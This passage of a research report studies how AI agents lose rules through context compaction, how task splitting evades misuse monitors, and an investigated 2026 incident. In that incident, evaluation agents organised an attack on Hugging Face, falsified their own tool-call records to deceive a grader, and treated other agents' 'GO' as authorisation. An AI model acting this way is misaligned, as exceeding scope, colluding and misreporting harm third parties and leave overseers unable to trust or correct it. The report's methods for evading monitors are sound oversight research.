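The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether the rule was still in the compacted history. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 sessions where it had survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 sessions where it had not.

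Whether the agent broke the rule depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who switches to a cheaper summariser should therefore retest the agent, even if the agent has not changed.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Agents broke the rule in 7% of sessions when summaries were limited to 300 words, and in 28% when the limit was 15 words. But long runs go through several compactions, and the rate reached 78% after four. Anyone who can add text to what an agent reads may also be able to make its summaries omit a rule.

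Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as spending limits, and by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse dangerous requests even without a rule, but they can't know which channel a company uses for its status reports unless a rule tells them, so the difference does not show that summaries preserve safety norms better. Safety tests that consist of obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss most of the violations that compaction causes.

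The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, which the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points for the same rules in a user's instruction and by 45 points for rules in the agent's memory.

### How often rules survive in longer work

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on tasks that took hours. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, building on it, or using the internet. On average, the first compaction summary left out 0.9 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.9, although the harness had prompted for a summary that included constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so forgotten rules cannot explain why they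 began.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary dropped 19% of the instructions overall. It dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the requirements from the files it has already written, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation.

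Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with summaries and other compaction methods keeping only 17% of rules on average. Their tests mostly used smaller models and often inserted a rule at the start of a long history made by joining separate conversations. The 44 real sessions are probably a better guide to coding agents, but they are too few to give a general rate.

### Pinning the rules

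Chen's remedy is *constraint pinning*. The harness copies the rules into a protected list, puts them back word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still there. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% on all seven models. The agents completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the history, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

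Wang and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a small model reads each message from the user and adds any rules to a separate list. The list kept more than 90% of the rules in all three types of conversation they tested. Since both studies found large improvements with different tasks and models, pinning looks like a sound basic precaution. It has three weaknesses:

- **False authority.** Chen added a recent message that pretended to come from the operator and cancel the pinned rules. Agents then broke the rules in 17% of sessions. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this only to 10%, because the model still had to judge from text alone who was speaking. A real change of rules needs a channel that outsiders cannot imitate.
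- **Unstated rules.** The harness can pin only a rule that someone has put into words.
- **Disobedience.** In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait just after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For actions that nobody can undo, the harness should enforce the rule itself by blocking the tool call.

### Lost reasons and invented permissions

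Pinning also does not preserve the reasons behind a decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a coding agent that had found a way to do exactly what its user wanted. Compaction occurred before it built anything, and it then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the harness did not pass to the summariser.

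Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that point. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. Their own compaction method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, preserved the plan about twice as often as the default summary. They chose this session because compaction had caused a failure, so these results don't measure how common such failures are.

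Summaries can also add information that the original history does not support. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an item in its summary, and 22 of those items had no support in the earlier tool results. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that summaries can contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. Agents working from such summaries took an unauthorised action in 16 of 60 test runs, compared with none of 60 when they had the full history. The difference was smaller in an earlier set of runs, with 11 of 36 for summaries and 7 of 36 for the full history.

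A monitor that reads only the compacted history would think such an agent was following instructions. To find the mistake, the monitor has to compare the summary with the text the summary replaced.

### How condensed views go wrong

Software can condense an agent's history without using a model to summarise it, but this method can also lose facts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, built a program that reads an agent's log as it grows and compiles a short view for the agent and a human observer. They tested it mainly on chains of files. Each file contains a number and the name of the next file, and the agent has to report the sum of the numbers. The agent saw only the condensed view and its last five steps.

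The early versions failed, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp fixed the faults one at a time. The first row is from a simpler file-reading task, the last three are from chains of 120 files, and the rest are from chains of 30. Decimal scores run from 0 to 1.

| Fault | Score with the fault | Fix | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view named files but left out their contents | 0.20 | Include the values | 1.00 |
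| Each new number overwrote the previous one | 0 | Keep every number | 0, because of the next fault |
| The view silently showed only the last 40 of about 61 facts | 0 | Never shorten the list silently | Not given |
| Equal numbers from different files became one entry | Not given | Record the source of each number | 0.667 |
| The agent made mistakes adding up 30 numbers | 0.667 | Have the software keep a running total | 5 of 5 runs |
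| A full store discarded early numbers | Not given | Keep discarded numbers in the total | Not given |
| A file that the agent read again counted twice, making the total 65 too high | Not given | Recognise repeated readings | Not given |
| The total did not show which files it covered, so the agent added the latest one again | 25 of 30 runs | State the last file included | 29 of 30 runs |

A reader could not have spotted most of these faults from the view alone. One version was labeled "complete list" although the software had removed some entries. Ordinary summaries can fail in the same way. An agent that relied on summaries failed all three runs on 30 files with a limit of about 400 words, but succeeded in three of five without the limit.

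In the final test on 120 files, the agent succeeded in all 30 runs with the condensed view and in only 8 of 30 with its full history. It also succeeded in all 30 when it had the full history and was told to write notes at each step. So the complete record that an investigator needs is not always the best input for the agent.

The improvements depend on knowing in advance which facts will matter. When the agent instead had to alternate between adding and subtracting numbers, the running total was useless. In runs on chains of 60 files, the agent succeeded in 3 of 10 with the view and 6 of 10 with the full history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also developed the fixes on the same kind of task they used for the final test.

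The same caution applies to monitors. Two models answered questions about 12 real runs and scored 0.85 and 0.87 with the condensed view. The stronger model scored 0.48 when given the last part of the raw log instead. But the questions were about things the view was designed to show, such as which files the agent had used, and none covered why an agent had done something.

### What to record at each compaction

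A compaction record should include the text before and after compaction and the rules in force at the time. It should name the model that wrote the summary, because some models write much less reliable summaries than others. It should also identify the prompt used and state whether the summariser could read the agent's reasoning. Each line of the summary should point to its source, because summarising usually removes the information about where a fact came from (*Always-On Agents*, 2026).

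Here is such a record for the payments example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The history reached 90% of the context window |
| Text before | A pointer to the full history and its hash |
| Text after | The whole summary, including "older June file obsolete, remove" |
| Author | The agent's own model, using the harness's standard prompt |
| Rules in force | From the employee: explain the difference. From the agent's notes: ask before deleting anything |
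| Check | The rule about asking is missing from the summary |

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of a system that records compactions and other transfers of information. The system detected 98.3% of 120 runs with planted faults, compared with 23.3% for an OpenTelemetry-style log and 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. The system was designed to record these kinds of faults, so its advantage may be smaller in practice.

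Checking whether a summary preserves the rules is harder than storing the text. Software can search a summary for an exact name or number, but judging whether a reworded rule still means the same thing usually requires another model. If the provider returns the summary in encrypted form, neither check is possible. An operator who needs to check the summaries can have the harness write them instead of the provider.

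In the payments example, the harness would have had to pin the agent's note about asking first, as well as the employee's rules. A check for unsupported claims might have missed the problem, since the supplier's document did describe the older file as out of date. To catch it, the check would have had to trace who authorised the word "remove". Nobody had, so the harness could have deleted that word from the summary or asked the employee before the agent continued.

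## Tasks split into parts that are judged one at a time

Splitting a task into parts spreads it over several histories, so even the complete history of one part may not show a monitor what the whole task was for.

Suppose the employee in the payments example wants to get rid of the approvals. They ask one agent which files in the import folder contain approvals, a second to find files that cover the same payments, and a third to delete the older file in each pair. Each request looks like housekeeping. Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't help much, because no agent has enough information to state the employee's aim.

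In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how well this works. They built 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with audit records, and had a language model split each one into three to nine subtasks. Three guard models (classifiers for unsafe text) read each subtask alone and labelled about 97% harmless. Seven agents then attempted the tasks, and the researchers cleared the conversation between subtasks. Six agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones, even though refusing any one subtask counted as a refusal. Those six fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the split ones. Most of the remaining failures happened because the agents used the software wrongly.

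### Who splits tasks, and why

Most task splitting is harmless. *MS-Eval* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the harnesses that let a main agent delegate to isolated subagents, which keeps the details of their work from filling up the main agent's context window. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an orchestrator (the agent that hands out the work) gave proof-writing tasks to subagents that could not read its conversation and had only the instructions, notes and files it chose for them. It is therefore normal, and not suspicious, for a subagent not to know the overall aim.

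A person who wants to misuse agents splits the task before any agent sees it. The plan stays in that person's head or on their own computer, so the provider has no record of it.

An agent pursuing an unwanted goal could also split its work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code submissions. Giving monitors more of the history did not solve the problem. Only a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they built up caught the agent. In this case, the agent's own reasoning may contain the plan, if the agent wrote it down and the harness kept it.

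Delegation can also make an agent's own idea look like a user's order. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives the main agent's instruction as a user message, so a monitor that reads only the subagent's history sees a task that a user seems to have authorised. Claude Code's automatic approval system runs a classifier before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's real request and refuse to hand it over. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case something the subagent read diverted it from the task, but by then it can only add a warning.

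If the main agent in the payments example had told a subagent to delete the June file, the instruction would have looked as if it came from the employee. At the handover, the classifier could have compared the instruction with the employee's request, which was only for an explanation. Anthropic doesn't report results for handovers separately. Across all kinds of action, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent.

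### An espionage campaign made of small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which human misusers split their work into parts. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025). Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the intrusion work. Qasim (2025) reported that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and breached a small number of them.

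According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the attackers' orchestrating software ran outside Claude and split the attack into small tasks for Claude that resembled defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

The case shows that joining sessions can expose a split task, but not how many similar campaigns no one has reconstructed. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, found the same method of splitting tasks across sessions in attackers' prompt logs.

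### Monitors that judge the parts together

An early answer was the *sequential monitor*, which reads a user's requests as they arrive and judges each new one together with those before it. Yueh-Han Chen and others proposed a lightweight version in 2025, along with a set of harmful agent tasks that a model split into parts and people then checked. Later researchers have tested joining the parts at three scales.

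Pramod and colleagues turned 582 of those harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones into full agent conversations. One monitor rated only the agent's latest message, while another read the whole conversation so far and judged the tasks in it together.

**Across one user's sessions.** Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, put each subtask in a new session. This helped the attacker: attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single prompt, 26% when spread over one conversation and 37.4% when spread over separate sessions. Their detector, Magnet, works as follows:

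1. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs.
2. A language model reads what the agent produced in each session and marks any components it finds.
3. Magnet adds them to a permanent list for that user.
4. It flags the user when the list covers a large enough share of any one attack.

Brown and colleagues had a weak model split hacking exercises among stronger subagents that stood in for separate accounts. Their monitor scores how suspicious each request is and groups requests with similar meanings. A second language model reads a group's most suspicious requests together, but only if a new request looks suspicious or the group contains enough evidence from several sessions.

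| What the monitor joins | Attacks caught, parts judged alone | Attacks caught, parts judged together | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 78% | 96% | At most 10% of harmless conversations, for both |
| One user's sessions | 45% | 75% | About 4% of flags were wrong alone, about 5% together |
| Many accounts, 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | 75% | 81% to 87% | 2.7% of harmless conversations alone, 2.4% to 3.1% together |
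| Many accounts, 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | 55% | 66% | 1.5% of harmless conversations, for both |

Joining helped at every scale, but the rows are not comparable. The experiments with many accounts counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests, which is easier than recognising the whole plan.

The false alarms are also worse than they look. A 1.5% rate means blocking about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, and real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Isak and Dressman used a balanced set of scenarios. If half were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged roughly 4% of harmless users. At that rate, with one attacker per 1,000 users, only about one in fifty flagged users would be an attacker.

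A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each of six equally long subtasks processes 21 subtasks' worth of text instead of six. Magnet avoids this by reading each session once and keeping only the list. The grouping monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests because the second model seldom had to run.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. The monitor that judged the tasks together first flagged in this window in only 17% of attacks, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag may stop an attack, but it can also stop a user whose harmful request the agent was about to refuse. For most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the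 conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

The monitor that judged the tasks' overall purpose did little better than guessing when the harmful instruction came from a prompt injection. Another monitor, which had the same history but rated only the agent's current action, caught nearly all the injections and 94% of the split tasks. That makes it the better choice for an operator that faces both threats. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) suggests that the history still matters because single low-level actions, such as one step in a web browser, seldom reveal a harmful purpose. In that paper, monitors did better when they first summarised the actions and then judged them together.

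However, summaries can lose pieces of a split task. Isak and Dressman tested a detector that kept only each user's 20 most suspicious messages. It caught 72% of attacks, almost as many as Magnet. But when they copied one attack session 25 times, the copies displaced the other pieces, and its catch rate fell from 59% to 43%. Magnet's fell less, from 73% to 66%, because a component it has already listed adds nothing.

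### What two missing records can cost

An invented calculation shows how weak signs add up. A monitor starts with odds of harm of 1 to 1,000. A plan has six subtasks, each three times as likely to appear in a harmful plan as in harmless work. If the subtasks are independent pieces of evidence, each one that the monitor reads multiplies the odds by three:

odds after n subtasks = (1 ÷ 1,000) × 3ⁿ

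| Subtasks the monitor can join | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 to 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Four, because nobody logged the other two | 81 to 1,000 | 7.5% |
| All six | 729 to 1,000 | 42% |

An operator that investigates anything above 10% would investigate this plan if it had all six records, but not if it had only four. A monitor that judged each subtask alone would never go above 0.3%.

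Independence means that seeing one of these subtasks makes the others no more likely, both among harmless plans and among harmful ones. Subtasks in real work are seldom independent. An engineer who tests a company's own security may map its network, check for weak passwords and look for outdated software in one afternoon, so the second and third requests add little evidence to the first. If every subtask after the first multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of three, all six together would give a probability of about 2%. Multiplying can also understate the evidence when two common requests rarely occur together outside an attack. A monitor therefore has to judge the combination instead of just multiplying scores.

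The calculation also assumes that the six subtasks belong to one plan, but a monitor that searches millions of requests for subtasks that fit together will find some that fit by chance.

### The links to keep

To know which subtasks belong together, a monitor needs links between their records. Four are especially useful:

| Link | What it connects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parent task | All the work that one agent delegated | The orchestrator runs on someone else's computer |
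| Instruction passed | The subagent's work and the purpose it was given | The instruction leaves out the real purpose |
| Account | Separate sessions by the same user | The user has several accounts |
| Shared files | Agents that never exchange messages | Someone copies the files by a route outside the log |

Some harnesses already supply the first two, the parent and the instruction. In Anthropic's software for building agents, each message from a subagent carries the identifier of the tool call that started it. The parent normally passes on only the text of that call directly, so an operator that logs it has the subagent's full instructions. But some subagents can also message one another, and operators need to log those messages too. The delegation record described earlier has fields for the parent and the instruction, and would need two more for the account and the files.

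### Where joining fails

Someone who splits a task across several accounts removes the easiest way to link its parts. Isak and Dressman suggest connecting accounts through payment details, devices, login tokens or network addresses, though they tested none of these. Such links also let the provider track innocent customers more closely.

Grouping requests by meaning, as Brown and colleagues did, needs no account data. But six people spent two months attacking the monitor with a full view of its scores and groups, and they found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one plan over several groups. The researchers then had the monitor check several related groups for each request. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to place the parts of a harmful plan close together even when their topics differ. A second small model helps keep harmless requests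 on similar topics from being flagged. TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful plans with a false alarm rate below 0.2%. Each request needs only one quick pass through each model.

That result depends on harmless users and attackers making different requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied the case where both groups make the same requests. Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful program. They may belong to one attacker or to three strangers with ordinary uses for the parts. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies on those records must treat them alike.

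The researchers proved how much protection then costs. If the attacker gets one attempt and nothing distinguishes its requests from harmless ones for the same parts, the lowest possible rate of successful attacks is:

1 − B ÷ D, or zero if that is negative

B is the number of those harmless requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In the simplest example, 91 harmful tasks were split into 365 parts, with one harmless request for each part. Blocking one part of each task stops all 91 attacks but also blocks 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 25%. Stopping half the attacks blocks half as many harmless requests.

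They also tested ten monitors, including TwinGate, on 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts as the attacks. None stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of these requests or more than 0.5% of unrelated ones. A monitor given information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked nobody else. The other monitors therefore needed information linking the accounts, which better analysis of each request could not replace.

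Splitting a task across several providers creates the same gap, even if each provider identifies its own customers perfectly, because no provider has all the parts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but sharing usually requires one of the companies to have noticed something first. Zero-retention contracts make it even harder to connect the parts, since a provider may keep no earlier requests to compare with new ones.

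A company that runs its own agents can record every delegation that goes through its harness, whichever provider's model does the work. But agents can also pass work through a shared folder, a code comment or, as in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, a message board. If the company doesn't log that channel, the monitor may receive only four of six subtasks, with no sign that two are missing.

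## The 2026 Hugging Face incident as reconstructed from agents' traces

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI improvised a message board and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This incident has better records than most because outside researchers later read the agents' raw reasoning, but the records had gaps and the agents had falsified parts of them.

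### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

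Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal store, Artifactory, and some discovered they could create folders there whose names other agents could read. On 8 July, an agent posted a request for help after concluding that its task was impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had shared over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

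The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So many looked for a way to deceive the grader, and some thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the grader worked.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data and then ran their own commands on those servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They reached 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

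OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such grader. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night.

### How the investigators worked

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. Their two main sources were a copy of the board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. The copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were messages.

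The board was hard to understand on its own because the messages were strings of abbreviations written for agents that already knew the context. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often, was a stage of a joint project, and learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

They connected the two sources by tracing messages:

1. They searched the transcripts for the tool call that had posted a message.
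2. They used the writer's reasoning around that call to work out what the message meant and why the agent had sent it.
3. They looked for agents that had read the message and checked how it changed what those agents did.

For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. When OpenAI traced a sample of messages about the attack, it found that these transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. The investigators then took 100 random messages and found the exact tool call behind 93. They matched another six to an agent or its script without finding the action.

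The larger set changed their conclusions. They didn't discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the agents' own tool calls. An investigator who accepts a company's selection of suspicious logs can miss whatever the company didn't know to search for.

### What the reasoning revealed

A log of actions would show agents using stolen credentials to download private datasets, which suggests they wanted the answers to their tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the investigation, gave this as their goal. OpenAI also says that looking up solutions was a primary driver of the incident, but that most agents already had the correct flag.

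The agents' reasoning suggests that the imagined grader motivated them more than solutions or records of earlier attempts did. The investigators had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records. The analysing agents judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they say that the two motives were often hard to separate.

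The agents had been told to hack one target. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found many agents that wrote that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise, and none that concluded it was. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

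In a log of actions, an agent that refuses to join an attack looks the same as one that never considered it. The agents' reasoning shows that a few refused. One recognised that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes a second that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

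Other agents set narrower limits. One had a key that let it delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked account. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied.

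A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents tried to.

**Work assigned by other agents.** One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator.

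The board showed who had sent each assignment, and the reasoning showed how the recipients treated the assignments. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent stopped because it reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued, although no person had authorised anything.

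Without the reasoning, some runs would also have looked like technical failures. Agents ran risky experiments on their own software to gain information for the group, and some crashed or broke their own runs. One agent wrote "Sacrifice rational" as it weighed ending its run early for such an experiment, with a large budget remaining.

This evidence was available because the agents wrote their reasoning so openly. Many wanted to mislead the grader about their actions, but a search found none that planned to disguise their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the grader would not read it. A model that expects its reasoning to be read may be less open, as Astra was when OpenAI told it about a monitor.

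### Missing activity, times and messages

| Gap | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Board activity missing from the transcripts | A little under 10% |
| Part of that lost when containers were reset | 3% to 4% of the agents' activity |
| Times of individual actions | None recorded |
| Messages sent through other parts of Artifactory | At most 5% of those sent through Artifactory, according to OpenAI |
| Messages sent through outside services | Unknown, but probably a small minority |
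| Transcripts with falsified tool calls | At least 96, or about 7% |

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent transcript, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent later found messages there that it did not remember sending. Some other transcripts ended too early. In one case, a script an agent had started was still posting about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped.

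The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. To put actions in order, the investigators found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and estimating it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The test favoured parts of transcripts with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. Wijk and colleagues think such an error probably explains why one act of tampering seemed to come before the board existed.

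The agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory, files on an outside service, and Hugging Face datasets. The copy of the board does not include these exchanges.

The copy of the board may differ from what the agents originally wrote. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They think significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

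Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory cleared an earlier board.

### Falsified tool calls

At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They wrote that they wanted to fool the automated grader, and rarely wrote about deceiving people. In at least 96 transcripts, the record of a tool call did not match what had happened. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to have printed another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise.

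For these calls, the reasoning was more reliable than the record of actions, because the agents wrote openly about the tests and celebrated the ones that worked. A monitor with access only to actions would have been given the false result, although the agents' preparations were still visible in their earlier tool calls.

OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained false outputs. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the system had written it, which would fit the investigators' evidence. But OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The investigators' account of the transcripts' accuracy is more convincing because it includes specific examples.

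Other falsified calls may also remain undiscovered. Successful tampering could leave no sign in a transcript, and the search missed some cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that started the board. Some of the missing activity could also have contained evidence of tampering. After 13 July, a period for which the investigators had no transcripts, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems, which might have let them alter older records.

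Large-scale undetected tampering is unlikely to have occurred during the week the investigators studied, mainly because agents would probably have had to develop it in stages. The investigators found crude tests but no subtler falsifications. They also found no messages announcing a greater success, though they did not search the board thoroughly for them. Records from a separate system that the agents could not reach would have been better evidence, because investigators could have compared them with the transcripts. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical security infrastructure.

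### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or roughly 36 working years for all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

For each type of behaviour, such as deceiving people, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript and rated the most relevant entries from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, then wrote a report. The investigators checked selected passages but could not verify all of the agents' analysis because it ran to well over a thousand pages.

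The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A method for matching writers with readers returned about 110,000 messages, far more than the board contained, probably because it included many that agents had tried but failed to post. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

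GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given it a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, which the investigators asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

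This is especially worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. An AI investigator could lie to protect other agents, and reading their plans might make it more likely to cooperate with them. The investigators did not notice any lies but were not confident they would have noticed them. In a post archived by The Code, they said that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage but that overseeing AI was likely to get harder.

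Some findings are less vulnerable to these problems than others. A person can check whether a quoted message exists, and OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions to test the estimates. Claims that something almost never happened, such as the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people, are weaker because a reader that misses or excuses bad behaviour will make it look rare. Repeating the searches with a model from another developer would have been a useful check, but the report does not describe such a check.

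### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning in many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. It did not run these monitors on the evaluations involved in the incident. Other warnings did reach its staff, as the technical report shows:

| Date in 2026 | What agents were doing | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Leaving one another notes in Artifactory and using it to reach the internet | An internal team observed an agent doing both |
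| 27 June | Using administrator access to Artifactory that they had gained the day before | A security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but they advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloading Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Building a new board and attacking Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
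| 19 July | Taking control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security alert started the investigation that led to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders handling the failure on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But other staff had seen agents using one in May, and the team that responded on 27 June had also identified it.

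None of the security alerts that OpenAI describes depended on reading the agents' reasoning. In June, staff might have learned from the reasoning why the activity mattered, but they already knew enough to stop the evaluation and investigate.

### Would monitoring the reasoning have prevented the breach?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team to the first relevant activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That timing is plausible because about two and a half days passed between the first message after the rebuild and the first leak from a Hugging Face server. The evidence was also easy to recognise, as when one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

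With so many agents involved, even a poor monitor might have caught one. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of flagging each of the first 50 agents would have had a 92% chance of flagging at least one. But most of the agents ran on the same model and they wrote in similar ways, so a monitor that missed one would have been more likely to miss the others.

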